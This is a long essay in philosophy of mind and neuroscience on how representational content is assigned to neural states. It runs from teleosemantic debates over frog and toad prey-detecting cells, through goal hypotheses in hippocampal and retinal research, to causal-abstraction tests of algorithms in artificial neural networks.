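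In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the machinery that launches the tongue is the consumer. That machinery spread because it fed frogs, which it could do in the usual way only when there was food where the tongue went. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore gives the content on Millikan's theory as *frog food here, now*, though she has also written of "an edible bug". Either content deals with the distance problem by excluding light and retinal images, which do not feed frogs. A defender of Millikan can add that if the firing meant only *small dark moving thing*, its truth would not explain why the frog got a meal without the further fact that small dark moving things in ponds are usually food.

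One objection to Millikan's theory is that frogs also needed oxygen and gravity to benefit from the cell's signal, yet nobody thinks the cell represents oxygen. Her interpreters answer that the content includes only conditions specific to the signal, and there is just as much oxygen when the cell is silent. Karen Neander raises a harder objection, that the theory makes contents too specific. An infected fly may kill a frog, and so may a crow standing beside the fly, so the content would be something like *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Millikan replies that the frog's eye receives no information about infections or crows, so the visual system cannot have the function of signalling their absence.

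This reply has difficulty ruling out "uninfected food" without also ruling out "food". Because most flies are uninfected, a small dark moving shape makes both more likely. If raising the probability is enough for carrying information, the overly specific content is not ruled out. If a stricter link is necessary, it is not clear that the shape carries information about food either, because many such shapes are pellets.

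Paul Pietroski attacked Millikan's theory with a story about the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them an enjoyable brain state that occurs in response to red. Every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers, and so they happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this. On this theory, the state means that there are no snorf this way, and no kimu represents red at all. But a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

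Millikan accepts the result. She distinguishes the properties that cause a state from the properties it represents, and asks how else a tortoise could think of something as food, since nobody can see that a thing is nourishing. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding snorfs is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. Avoiding snorfs does explain why the kimu's ancestors survived, but seeing red can also be a reason to climb a hill, as when people climb one to watch the sunrise, and the flag case remains a serious problem for Millikan's view.

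David Papineau's theory also explains content by use, but it begins with desires. The content of a desire is the effect for which selection or learning favoured it, and the content of a belief is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desire. If a hungry person's belief sends her to the fridge, it is the belief that there is food in the fridge. A frog probably has neither beliefs nor desires, and in 1998 Papineau held that contents in such simple creatures were indeterminate. By 2016 he had extended the theory to them, taking a state's content to be the condition that ensures that the resulting behaviour fulfils the whole system's function.

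### Neander: what selection tuned the senses to

Neander focuses instead on the system that produces the state. In her terms, a visual system responds to something when that thing causes it to change, and selection can favour a system for responding to one thing and not another. A sensory state represents whatever cause the system has the function of responding to. The frog's ancestors had eyes sensitive to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. So the firing means *small dark moving thing*, even though selection favoured that sensitivity because such things were often food. For the same reason, the kimu's state represents red.

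She needs a further clause to exclude light and retinal images, because a frog cannot respond to a fly without responding to them. The clause relies on the fact that one response is a means to the other. Selection favoured responding to the image because that was a way of responding to the small dark moving thing, not the other way round.

Ewert's experiments on toads provide some support for placing the content outside the animal. His group moved squares of various sizes in circles around free-moving toads at various distances. A square 1 centimetre across at a distance of 10 centimetres and one 2 centimetres across at 20 centimetres would both take up about 5.7 degrees of the visual field. A retinal cell responds to that angle, so it would respond the same way to both squares, whereas the tectal cells responded to the squares' actual sizes. Earlier recordings from toads immobilized with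 drugs had found that tectal cells, like retinal cells, responded to the angle, so the result depends on studying an animal that can move.

The usual objection to Neander's account is that it leaves too little room for error, since it implies that a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. She can reply that there is less error than people assumed, but still some. A cell that fired at something large and looming would be in error, and so would the T5.2 cells of a toad with pretectal damage when they respond to an anti-worm. This seems right for the damaged toad but is less satisfying for a healthy frog with a mouthful of plant debris. Neander can attribute the frog's failure to its environment, where not everything that looks like a fly is one.

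The content that Neander's theory assigns also depends on which feature of the stimulus one takes to matter. Toads turn and snap at the leading end of a black strip that moves like a worm across a white background, where a worm's head would be. When Ewert's group moved a white strip across a black background, the toads aimed at the trailing end and usually snapped behind it. In both cases, the toads responded to the place where the scene darkens. If the cells represent where that darkening happens, they represented it correctly both times and the error was in the toads' aim. If they represent where the front of a wormlike thing is, they misrepresented it in the case of the white strip. Neander's means-to-an-end clause supports the second reading if selection favoured responding to darkening as a way of finding the front of wormlike things.

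Other critics object to the requirement that a represented property cause the state that represents it. An animal may judge distance from cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it, and Todd Ganson argues that Neander's theory does not allow the resulting states to represent distance. Millikan and others point out that we can think about tomorrow even though tomorrow does not cause our thoughts. This example does not refute Neander's theory, which covers only sensory states, but it means that thoughts need another theory.

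Learning complicates both accounts. A hand-fed toad loses much of its selectivity and begins to respond to things that a wild toad would ignore. If researchers inactivate a part of its forebrain that corresponds to the hippocampus, the selectivity returns. Suppose the T5.2 cells of a hand-fed toad fire at its keeper's hand. If only natural selection counts, this looks like an error on either theory. But Millikan allows learning to create functions, and in this toad's recent past the hand went with food. Neander also mentions that learning calibrates the cells. On both theories, whether the firing is an error depends on which part of the toad's history matters.

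### Artiga: the property that explains the others

Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, thinks Millikan is partly right. Looking at the consumer rules out nearer causes, such as light on the retina, as what the state represents. But the thing the consumer needed was a small, nourishing, non-poisonous fly, and all of these properties help to explain why the frog's ancestors did well.

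Nicholas Agar included all of these properties in the content, or at least several, so that the frog represents small, dark, moving food. Artiga thinks this solves one problem by creating another. Determinate content is not enough, since a theory on which every mental state means *today is Tuesday*, to use Neander's example, would also provide it. Manolo Martínez proposed in 2013 that the content is the natural kind that keeps the properties together, which for the frog is something like *fly*. Artiga likes the idea but doubts that everything an animal can represent, such as redness, is such a kind. He also thinks that Martínez can no longer exclude light on the retina as the content, because he has set the consumer aside.

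On his own theory, a state represents whichever of the properties left by Millikan's account best explains why the rest occur together. His example is the dragonfly, which has neurons that respond to small moving targets and catches its prey on about 95 per cent of attempts. Suppose it ate only mosquitoes. Being a mosquito explains why the prey is small, why it flies and why it is nourishing. Being small does not explain why it is nourishing, and being nourishing does not explain why it flies. The neurons therefore represent mosquitoes, because being a mosquito explains the most other properties on the list. In the same way, a honeybee collecting water to cool its hive represents water, because being H2O explains why it is liquid, why it evaporates and why its evaporation cools.

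Real dragonflies also eat aphids, leafhoppers and many other insects. Being an aphid explains nothing about mosquitoes, so no single kind of insect can be the content. Artiga therefore accepts a "slightly disjunctive" content, such as *mosquito or aphid or leafhopper*, and says that *bug* would be an approximately accurate translation. This is reasonable for the dragonfly but awkward for the toad. Artiga says that toads snap at cardboard because they falsely represent a fly, but Ewert's prey category includes beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes. The only English words that cover that list are *prey* and *food*, which name the sort of property his theory was designed to exclude. The disjunction problem returns in a milder form, because the disjunction no longer includes pellets and cardboard.

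Artiga gives three reasons for thinking that the property that explains the others should be the content. First, many naturalistic theories already treat content as a compact explanation of why a state exists, and his theory takes that idea one step further. Second, the content *fly* makes sense of a toad that notices dark shapes, catches small objects and digests what it catches. Third, the contents his theory assigns roughly match those assigned by science and common sense. This last reason assumes that scientists have a view about what the content is.

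### Withrington: benefit and cause together

Withrington (2024) argues in *Frogs recognize prey* that the frog's cell represents prey. In *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication*, he explains the theory behind this claim and extends it to animal signals. He keeps Millikan's condition that the content must be what made the behaviour beneficial, and adds a version of Neander's condition that the content must also be among the causes of the signal. The absence of snorf never causes the kimu's state, so it cannot be the content. Pellets cause the frog's cell to fire, but snapping at them never benefited frogs. Flies and other prey meet both conditions.

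Withrington draws support from how ethologists study recognition. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for big cats, eagles and snakes. When researchers play the "leopard" call from a loudspeaker, the monkeys run up trees. At the "eagle" call they look up and take cover, and at the "snake" call they search the ground. Young vervets give the eagle call for many harmless birds and improve as they grow up. Ethologists describe the calls for harmless birds as mistakes, and he thinks a theory of content should count them as mistakes too.

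To apply his second condition to the frog, he would have to say whether it concerns the properties that cause the cell to fire or the objects that have them. A fly causes the cell to fire by being small, dark and moving, and its being prey adds nothing. If the condition concerns properties, it leads back to Neander's view. If it concerns objects, a property that makes no difference to the cell can be part of its content, and Neander's reason for the condition no longer applies. He could reply that it is too strict to require every property in the content to make a causal difference. A leopard sets off the vervet's call by its shape, spots and movement, and nobody concludes that the call means *spotted moving shape*. But the vervet's call depends on far more than the few features that make the frog's cell fire, so the comparison may not carry over.

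### A report or an instruction

The cells' signals might also be commands to the tongue. Ewert reports that T5.2 cells in the part of the tectum where stimulation produces snapping send axons towards the motor neurons of the jaw and tongue. He compares the mechanism to the head of Janus, with one face towards the senses and the other towards the muscles. Millikan counts such states as pushmi-pullyu representations, so the frog's signal would mean roughly *food there, snap there*.

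One of the recordings is mild evidence against the view that the signal is purely an instruction. In an inattentive toad, the cells still distinguish worms from anti-worms even though the toad does not respond, which looks more like a weak report than a weak instruction. The cells also fall silent once the snap begins, but this fits either reading, since by then an instruction would be finished and a report would have served its purpose. All of this is also consistent with the signal being both a report and an instruction.

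Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that adding the combined view to the core of teleosemantics would make every representation both a description and an instruction. This would include beliefs, which theorists usually take to describe without directing. It would also undermine a main reason for introducing the pushmi-pullyu category, which was to set simple signals apart.

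### Whether the science can decide

An independent check would help in choosing among so many principles. In *How Frogs See the World* (2012), Schulte calls the usual appeals to intuition a dubious strategy and proposes to ask which contents fit the best scientific explanations of animal behaviour. He concludes that Millikan's theory fails this test for the frog, because it wrongly leaves being small, dark and moving out of the content and includes being frog food. Neander (2017) uses a similar test on the toad. She argues that when vision scientists explain how the toad's brain processes what it sees, they refer to a wormlike configuration of visible features. The T5.2 cells stay quiet when prey does not look wormlike, so *prey* describes their behaviour only loosely.

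The test assumes that scientists ascribe contents consistently. Lettvin and colleagues spoke of bug detectors, while remarking how easily small moving objects fool a frog. Ewert considers calling the T5.2 cells "worm detectors" but prefers "prey-detectors", because they also respond to things that are not wormlike and their output measures how probable it is that a stimulus fits the toad's prey category. Neander's opponents can cite his choice of name, but she can cite his definition of the prey category, which is based on shape, specifically the ratio of an object's length to its width as it moves.

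*No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content*, a 2026 conference abstract, finds the same looseness in research on moths. A type of cell in moths' ears that helps them escape from bats represents bats' echolocation calls according to one study, the risk of predation according to another, and ultrasound according to a third. The abstract argues that scientists' own words cannot test a theory of content if they vary this much. A theorist can try to work out what content a scientific explanation needs, as Neander does. But the abstract objects that her step from *the cells are causally sensitive to wormlike things* to *the cells represent wormlike things* requires the premise that a state represents only what it is causally sensitive to. That premise comes from Neander's theory and not from the ethologists, so the test was bound to favour her.

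The charge is largely fair, though Neander has a partial answer. Vision scientists commonly hold that the brain represents the surface features of things, such as edges and colours, before it represents deeper properties such as whether they are edible. That principle does not come from her theory, and a content of *frog food* alone seems to violate it. But the principle does not establish that the tectum represents *wormlike thing*. The toad's retina could represent size and contrast, and its tectum, one stage later, could represent prey, which would also fit the principle.

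In *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, Egan accepts Neander's account of the toad and thinks it should end the argument among teleosemanticists. She also approves of Neander's argument against Dretske's suggestion that a state represents whatever is most probable when it occurs. Prey is more likely to be somewhere in a large area than at one spot within it, just as *fly or pellet* is more probable than *fly* at the pond. Dretske's suggestion therefore implies that the cells represent the prey's location much less precisely than the toad's aim requires.

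Egan denies that selection, or even content, helps explain how a toad recognizes prey. A scientist has to find the relevant cells and establish exactly what makes them fire before anyone can say what selection favoured the cells for, so she thinks teleosemanticists have the order of explanation backwards. On her view, saying that the cells represent wormlike things is a convenient gloss on their response profile. The gloss lets scientists say that the cells misrepresent when something else sets them off, but scientists could say everything they wanted to say about the toad in causal terms.

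Egan's view still allows for error. She thinks scientists in this field explain a capacity by finding a mathematical function that the system computes, and that this function sets a standard of correctness. Suppose a device adds, and some of its states stand for numbers. If it enters the states for 57 and 43 and then the state for 99, it has made a mistake, whatever its history. Something like this might apply to the toad, whose tectum combines an excitatory signal with an inhibitory one from the pretectum, and so weighs an object's length against its width. If the tectum fired at a crosswise strip, it would then be miscalculating, or malfunctioning if the damage were severe enough.

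But the standard depends on the choice of function, just as in the earlier cases it depended on the choice of content. After pretectal damage, the toad's cells correctly compute a different function, one that ignores width. To count this as getting the old function wrong, we have to say that the cells ought to be computing the old one. Egan would point out that scientists begin from something the animal succeeds at, in this case recognizing prey, and that the damaged toad no longer succeeds. But "prey" is the word over which the teleosemanticists disagree. A scientist who began from the toad's success at picking out long, thin moving things could run the same experiments on the same cells, and would have no reason to count a snap at a strip of black card as a failure.

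## Goals and tasks in the attribution of content

A *goal hypothesis* is an assumption about what a system, or a part of it, is for or is trying to do. Two scientists adopt different goal hypotheses if one starts from the toad's success at catching prey and the other from its success at picking out long, thin moving things. Baker and colleagues say that scientists often build such assumptions into their methods without stating them.

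### What a goal hypothesis contributes

The rat in the maze has little use for the texture of the walls unless it wants to climb out. Suppose a cell in its brain fires whenever the rat faces a wall that looks rough. If a researcher paints a smooth wall to look rough, the cell fires there too.

| What the rat is trying to do | What matters about the wall | Firing at the painted wall | What uses the signal |
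|---|---|---|---|
| Get through the maze by remembered turns | Only where it is | Neither right nor wrong | Nothing |
| Get through the maze by landmarks | How it looks | Correct | Memory for the route |
| Climb out | Whether claws will grip it | Error | Whatever plans the climb |

The recordings are the same in every row, but the goal hypothesis determines which information is relevant, which firings are mistakes, and where to look for the process that uses the signal. A researcher who assumed that rats rely on remembered turns would probably treat the cell's activity as noise. Baker and colleagues point out that analyses of this kind often treat any leftover variation as noise, even though it may reflect something unmeasured in the surroundings.

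Goals can also be more or less general. A rat may solve a maze to find food, and find food to stay alive. If its goal is just to stay alive, almost anything about the wall might be relevant, and the hypothesis rules out very little. Time matters as well, since an animal still learning a maze has more use for its overall layout than one that only has to get through it once. But a system does not necessarily represent everything relevant to its goal. A robot whose legs suit many kinds of ground may not need to represent the ground, even though the ground strongly affects its walking.

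A goal hypothesis can also concern a part of the brain. For example, the fusiform face area's response to a face-like socket counted as an error on the assumption that the area's job is to help people find other people. The argument for giving it this job is that faces matter more to people than sockets do. But faces would matter just as much if the area's job were to pick out anything with roughly the layout of a face, so that a later stage could check it. The response to the socket would then be correct, and if the person were fooled, the later stage would have failed. The case of the patient who saw illusory faces when researchers stimulated the area does not show which account is right, because a strong enough signal might get a false candidate past the later stage.

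### Sound in the hippocampus

Place cells in the hippocampus are a standard example of neurons whose content seems settled. In *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit*, Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017) recorded from the same region while rats did a task in which place did not matter. When a rat pushed down a joystick, a tone started at 2 kilohertz and rose in pitch until the rat let go. The rat earned water if it let go while the tone was between 15 and 22 kilohertz. The pitch rose faster on some trials than on others, so a rat could not succeed just by waiting a fixed time. The rats let go in the target range on about 71 per cent of trials.

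Of 2,208 hippocampal cells, 40 per cent changed their firing during the task. Some fired when the rat pressed or released the joystick. Others fired around a particular pitch, however quickly the tone reached it, much as a place cell fires at one spot on a track. The response depended heavily on what the rat was doing. When three of the rats heard similar rising tones with no joystick to work, only 1.7 per cent of 295 cells responded, compared with 31.1 per cent of the same cells during the task. When two other rats heard the tones passively but received a reward after each one, 20.2 per cent of cells responded.

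Many of the cells active in the sound task also mapped space. When the rats foraged for pellets, 295 of the recorded cells behaved as place cells, and a quarter of these were active in both tasks. Aronov and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex may map any continuous quantity that matters to the task, and that the well-known spatial patterns arise because location is one such quantity.

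Suppose a cell fires when a rat is in the north corner of a box and also when it hears an 8-kilohertz tone. The cell might represent the north corner and fire at the tone by accident. It might represent *north corner or 8 kilohertz*. Or it might represent how far the rat has got in its current task, which depends on position in one task and pitch in the other. A researcher who thinks the hippocampus is for navigation will be drawn to the first view, and one who thinks it is for tracking progress through any task will be drawn to the third.

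John O'Keefe, who discovered place cells, argues with Krupic (2021) in *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* that the experiment by Aronov and colleagues lacked a necessary control, because they never tested the same sound-responsive cells in a second location. The cells might therefore respond to a tone only in a particular place. In an earlier study by Itskov and colleagues, rats heard four sounds on two platforms in the same laboratory, and had to turn left for two of the sounds and right for the other two. Of the cells that responded to the sounds, 87 per cent did so for only one of the four combinations of platform and turn. After reviewing dozens of studies, O'Keefe and Krupic conclude that when researchers vary the location, responses to smells, sounds and objects almost always depend on it. One exception they discuss is a study in which 10 of 127 cells responded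 to an odour and to nothing else that the researchers varied.

An experiment could test this part of the dispute by training the rats in two rooms and checking whether the cells keep their preferred pitch. If they did not, there would be good reason to count place as part of their content in both tasks. If they did, a defender of the spatial view could still reply that the rat's brain might be using its map of space to handle pitch. People associate higher tones with higher points in space, and *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features* mentions this as a possible explanation of the overlap between the cells for pitch and the cells for place.

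We also do not know whether the rats used these cells to do the task. Aronov and colleagues note that a rat could have succeeded by waiting for one pitch and letting go, and that animals can use this strategy in other tasks without a hippocampus. They recorded from the cells but did not interfere with them. The rat's goal explains why pitch was relevant to the rat, but does not show that any later process got pitch information from the hippocampus.

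### Pressure on the eyeball

Retinal cells also respond to pressure on a closed eye, which is a clearer case of firing by accident. In *Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs?*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein ask why nobody concludes that these cells represent touch as well as light.

Neuroscientists usually test rival claims about content by trying more stimuli. If a cell responds to pictures of faces but might really be responding to ovals or noses, they can show the subject ovals that are not faces and noses on their own, then favour the hypothesis that best predicts the responses. If a researcher used this method to choose between *light* and *light or pressure* as what visual cells represent, she would press on the eye, see the cells fire, and have to choose *light or pressure*. Neuroscientists consider that conclusion absurd. Similarly, alcohol affects the balance system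 of the inner ear, but nobody thinks that this system represents how much someone has drunk.

Most other sciences do not have this difficulty. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, observes that if an electron failed to attract a positive charge, physicists would count this against their theory rather than say that the electron had made a mistake. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein conclude that neural data alone cannot decide between rival contents. They think neuroscientists rule out pressure as the content of visual activity because neuroscientists believe that eyes evolved for seeing.

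In people, we can argue that the signal represents light because the rest of the brain treats it as light. The person reports seeing something and would look towards it. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes we already know that the later state is an experience of light. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein imagine a sea creature to which the argument doesn't apply. Its receptors respond to both light and touch, and it moves in the direction of whichever receptors are active. Suppose we discover that its ancestors' food tended to be near well-lit areas, and find no similar benefit from moving towards a touch. We could then say that these are light receptors and that the response to touch is a side effect. But if food had often brushed against the ancestors before they ate it, we would have a reason to say that the receptors were for both.

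By this standard, the claim that the hippocampal cells represent pitch is stronger than the claim that the retina represents pressure. The retina's response to pressure on the eye has seldom been useful to anyone, whereas following the pitch earned the rats water. If silencing the cells made the rats worse at the task, it would be hard to dismiss the cells' firing as a side effect.

Scientists often disagree about the function itself. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein describe a cell in the visual cortex that responds only to long, rope-like shapes. A scientist who thinks such cells help the animal avoid danger may say that the cell represents snakes and misrepresents a garden hose as a snake. Another, who thinks they help the animal see the scene accurately, may say that the cell represents long objects and does so correctly for both snakes and hoses. In Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's view,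 only agreement about the cell's function will settle what it represents.

### Where the goals come from

The philosopher Nicholas Shea has proposed a general account of which outcomes count as successes, which he calls *task functions*. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions. First, the system must produce it robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances. Second, either a designer must have intended the system to produce it, or the outcome must have helped to sustain itself by contributing to reproduction, learning or the organism's survival. Reaching the cheese is a task function of a rat that can get there from several starting points and has learned to do so because it found cheese there. Leaving droppings in the maze is not a task function, even if the rat does it reliably.

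On Shea's account, a scientist can be wrong about the task. Shea leaves it to the theorist to decide which behaviours can count as successes, and does not treat cognitive scientists as the authorities on this. He wants to make sense of how they explain behaviour, but accepts that he may have to reclassify some of their cases. Swampman would have no task functions when he first appeared, but would acquire them as he survived and learned. The account has difficulty when two descriptions of the same behaviour both seem to meet its conditions. Frogs robustly catch small dark moving things and robustly catch food, and both have contributed to their survival. Shea's definition needs further support before we can use it to choose between these descriptions.

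Buckner looks instead to what a system is likely to learn. On his theory, a state represents whatever it would probably come to track better if properly functioning error-correction learning changed it. When his three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. She had never been able to distinguish cats from tigers, so her past abilities do not make this an error. But she was likely to learn the difference, as other children do, so Buckner thinks her state already meant *cat*. Failed predictions drive this kind of learning. An animal that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck expects feathers and quacking, and adjusts when it finds neither.

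This theory suggests new experiments. Low-ranking chimpanzees prefer to take food that a dominant chimpanzee cannot see. For two decades, researchers have disagreed about whether the chimpanzees represent what the other animal sees or only the direction of its gaze, because both hypotheses fitted the results. Buckner thinks an animal that represents seeing should be able to learn new signs of it that do not involve gaze. With Bugnyar and Reber, he taught ravens to look through a peephole at an experimenter hiding food, so that they could steal it. The ravens then hid their own food next to an open peephole while the researchers played recordings of another raven. They behaved as they did when another raven was watching, although none was in view. A sceptic could say that the ravens represented *gaze or open peephole*, but would have to add to this list each time they learned a new sign.

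On this theory, the content of a state depends on the learner's surroundings as well as on the learner. A child who would never again see a tiger, or hear anyone talk about one, might have no reason to stop counting tigers as cats. Two children in the same present state could therefore mean different things because their futures differed. Buckner accepts that a frog that never stops snapping at pellets has no contents of this sophisticated kind, though he allows that it may have simpler ones. If a hand-fed toad's learning counts as error correction, its growing response to its keeper's hand might be an improvement.

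A third possibility is that the scientist's questions fix the task. In the workshop slides *What are representations for?*, Cao (2022) distinguishes four notions of representation, including one on which a representation is anything that plays a certain role, such as carrying information for a user. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein assume that what neurons represent does not depend on scientists' interests, and they list Cao's 2022 article *Putting Representations to Use* among the alternatives. If content does depend on scientists' interests, one researcher studying how rats find their way and another studying how they climb can attribute different contents to the same cell without either being wrong. Baker and colleagues say something similar about states that scientists identify by their potential usefulness.

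This would explain why some disagreements between laboratories never end. A drawback is that whether the face area's response to a socket is an error would not depend only on the person whose brain it is. The choice of task need not be arbitrary, however, because a scientist wants to explain what the animal does, and a task the animal never performs will not help her.

### Who uses a representation

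Calling a state useful implies that something can use it, which may suggest a little person in the head reading the signals. Baker and colleagues avoid this by defining the user as whatever process or entity takes up the state and performs the task. The user is often the whole animal, as when a mouse uses a representation of its surroundings to find its way, but it can also be a part of the animal. Each stage of the visual system, for example, uses what it receives from the stage before.

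A state may have one content for the whole animal and another for a part. Buckner mentions Mark Rowlands's proposal that many cases of indeterminate content come from confusing the functions of an animal's parts with those of the animal. In the frog, one part may have the function of responding to small dark moving things, while the frog as a whole has to feed itself. This distinction would remove some of the conflict between Neander and Millikan, but not all of it, because Millikan's consumer is also a part of the frog.

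A representation's user can also be outside the animal that has it. Some birds pretend to be injured to lure a predator away from their young, and Baker and colleagues suggest that such a bird is using the predator's representation of it as injured prey. This works only because the predator uses the representation in the ordinary way. In other cases, an outside user changes the content. To a baby, its distress may represent only its own discomfort, but for the baby and parent together, it represents a need for help. Someone could also use the pattern of electrical activity in a person's brain as a password, ignoring whatever the activity represented to that person.

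The researcher by the pond could likewise use the frog's cell to count flies. It would count them fairly well, and for her purposes each firing at a pellet would be a miscount, but this would not show that the frog had made a mistake.

### Whether the reasoning is circular

Suppose a scientist watches the rats let go of the joystick at high pitches and infers that they are aiming for a target range. She uses this inferred goal to interpret some of their cells as representing pitch. She then explains why the rats let go when they do by saying that they represent pitch. She seems to have assumed what she set out to explain.

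Such inferences are hard to avoid. Kay, Bonnen, Denison and colleagues (2023) point out that in a typical experiment, the scientist can observe the stimulus, the instructions, the neural activity and the behaviour, but has to infer the task that the observer is actually performing. Even human volunteers have to interpret their instructions, and may not do so as the scientist intended.

Relying on one hypothesis to interpret the evidence for another is normal in science. Astronomers rely on optics to interpret what they see through a telescope, which is harmless because there is plenty of other evidence for optics. The reasoning is viciously circular if the only evidence for a goal is the behaviour that the goal is meant to help explain, especially if the scientist changes the goal whenever the behaviour does not fit.

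Suppose a rat runs through a maze 100 times. It stops at the cheese 80 times and in an empty dead end 20 times, and one cell fires whenever it stops. One researcher says that the rat wants cheese and that the cell represents *cheese here*, so the cell is wrong 20 times. Another says that the rat also likes to rest in the dead end and that the cell represents *good place to stop*, so it is never wrong. If the second researcher's only evidence that the rat likes the dead end is that it stops there, she could explain away any mistake in the same way.

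But she can test her hypothesis without recording from the cell. If the rat goes to the dead end to rest, it should still go there after a large meal, and it might climb over a barrier to get there. If it goes there by mistake while looking for cheese, it should go less often after being fed or after finding the dead end empty. Whichever hypothesis survives these tests can then help to interpret the cell.

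Aronov and colleagues had evidence of this kind, none of which came from the brain. They restricted the rats' water and decided when a rat would earn some, so they had good reason to think the rats were working for it. They also checked whether the rats were following the pitch or estimating the time. When the rats let go, the elapsed time varied by about 15 per cent of its average, and the pitch by only about 5 per cent.

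Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggest looking at evolutionary changes and at how changes in the environment affect behaviour over different timescales. They warn against unjustified stories about what evolution selected something for. With machines, one can often ask the designer.

Buckner faces a more specific charge of circularity. He says that a state's content depends on where learning is taking it, and that learning responds to misrepresentation. But misrepresentation seems to presuppose that the state already has content. Buckner answers that the brain only has to notice a failed expectation, such as expected quacking that did not occur, and never has to compare a state with its eventual content. Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, also tries to avoid assuming content. He identifies a system's computations by their function, without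 mentioning what its states represent, and then uses the computations to help explain representation.

These strategies still require finding out the function of a part, which is harder than finding out the goal of a whole animal. An experimenter can make a rat hungry or move its cheese, but there is no equivalent test for its hippocampus. Damage provides some evidence: according to O'Keefe and Krupic, rats without a working hippocampus can usually tell two smells apart and recognize one they smelled recently. But in an experiment where they were given a series of smells in one place, they were very poor at judging which of two had come first. This suggests that the hippocampus is for remembering sequences of any kind.

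In a later experiment, each smell had its own location. Rats with hippocampal damage failed the standard version of the test, but did as well as healthy rats when the smells appeared in new locations and only the smells could guide them. O'Keefe and Krupic take this to mean that the hippocampus remembers the order of smells *in places*, and that a simpler system can compare how recent the smells are without using their locations. That fits the second experiment well but the first less well, since the simpler system should have been able to help there too.

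## Artificial neural networks, where every state can be changed

Nobody can silence just the cells in a rat's hippocampus that respond to a tone. If imprecise tools were the whole problem in finding out what a neural state represents, it would disappear in an artificial neural network, a program made of layers of simple units, each of which combines numbers from the layer before. A researcher can read the value of every unit, set any unit to any number, and rerun the network on the same input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* points out that only computing resources limit such experiments.

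### Testing a proposed algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is a method for checking whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The usual example is the hierarchical equality task, which the psychologist David Premack introduced in the 1980s. The task is to judge whether two pairs of things show the same relation. For two diamonds and two smiling faces, the answer is yes, because both pairs match. It is also yes for a diamond and a square beside a smile and a frown, because both pairs differ. For two diamonds beside a smile and a frown, the answer is no. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do the task if someone first teaches them symbols that help. Neural networks can learn it in a general way with ordinary training methods, which some psychologists had doubted.

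One algorithm for the task has three steps:

1. Set B1 to 1 if the first pair match and to −1 if they differ.
2. Set B2 to 1 if the second pair match and to −1 if they differ.
3. Answer yes if B1 and B2 are equal, and otherwise no.

A network could give the right answers without following an algorithm's steps, so researchers intervene on both the network and the algorithm and compare the results. They run two inputs and copy part of the internal state from one run into the other.

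| | First pair | Second pair | B1 | B2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | Two diamonds | Smile and frown | 1 | −1 | No |
| Input 2 | Diamond and square | Two smiles | −1 | 1 | No |
| Input 1, with B1 from input 2 | | | −1 | −1 | Yes |

To test the network, a researcher runs input 2 and records the part of the state that she thinks carries B1. She then runs input 1, replaces that part with the recorded values and lets the remaining layers run. If the network now outputs yes, its output matches the algorithm's prediction. It outputs no for both inputs when nothing is replaced, so she cannot have produced the yes by copying over an answer.

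She repeats this with many pairs of inputs. The proportion of swaps that give the predicted answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, and guessing would score about 50 per cent on this task. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high score to mean that the network faithfully implements the algorithm. But as *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes, an abstraction is only as strong as the set of interventions on which it holds, and these swaps test only values that real inputs produce.

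### Rotating the state space

In trained networks, researchers could not find a group of individual units that carried B1 and passed this test, and they found a match only after rotating the state space. A toy layer shows why, with one unit that holds B1 + B2 and a second that holds B1 − B2. Input 1 gives the units the values (0, 2), and input 2 gives them (0, −2). Swapping unit 1 changes nothing, because it holds 0 both times. Swapping unit 2 changes B1 and B2 together, which turns the state into the one for input 2. The network answers no after either swap.

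The sum of the two units, however, is always twice B1, and their difference is always twice B2, so B1 is present but spread over both units. Input 1 has a sum of 2 and a difference of −2. If the researcher replaces the sum with the −2 from input 2 and keeps the difference, the units become (−2, 0), the state for two mismatched pairs, and the network answers yes. On a graph with the two units as axes, the sum and the difference lie along a second pair of axes at 45 degrees to the first.

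Real layers have far more units and so far more possible rotations. *Distributed alignment search* starts with some rotation, performs the swaps, and keeps adjusting the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

Redescribing a state by rotating it seems harmless, since a rotation loses no information and preserves every distance. More elaborate redescriptions can be misleading. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a circuit that computes the answer to the equality task in one step and separately records whether the first pair match, though this record has no effect on the answer. The second pair match exactly when the record and the answer agree, so a researcher can redescribe the circuit as one that contains both B1 and B2 and compares them. To "set B1" in this circuit, she would have to change the rule it uses to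 compute the answer.

### When every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how far this can go. If researchers may use any reversible redescription of each layer, then every algorithm matches every network, provided that five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is endless. Texts and digital images qualify.
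- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- In every layer, for each possible output, there is some state that would lead to it.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The last condition limits "every algorithm" to those that give the right answers on ordinary inputs, so the theorem does not apply to, for example, an adding machine and a chess program.

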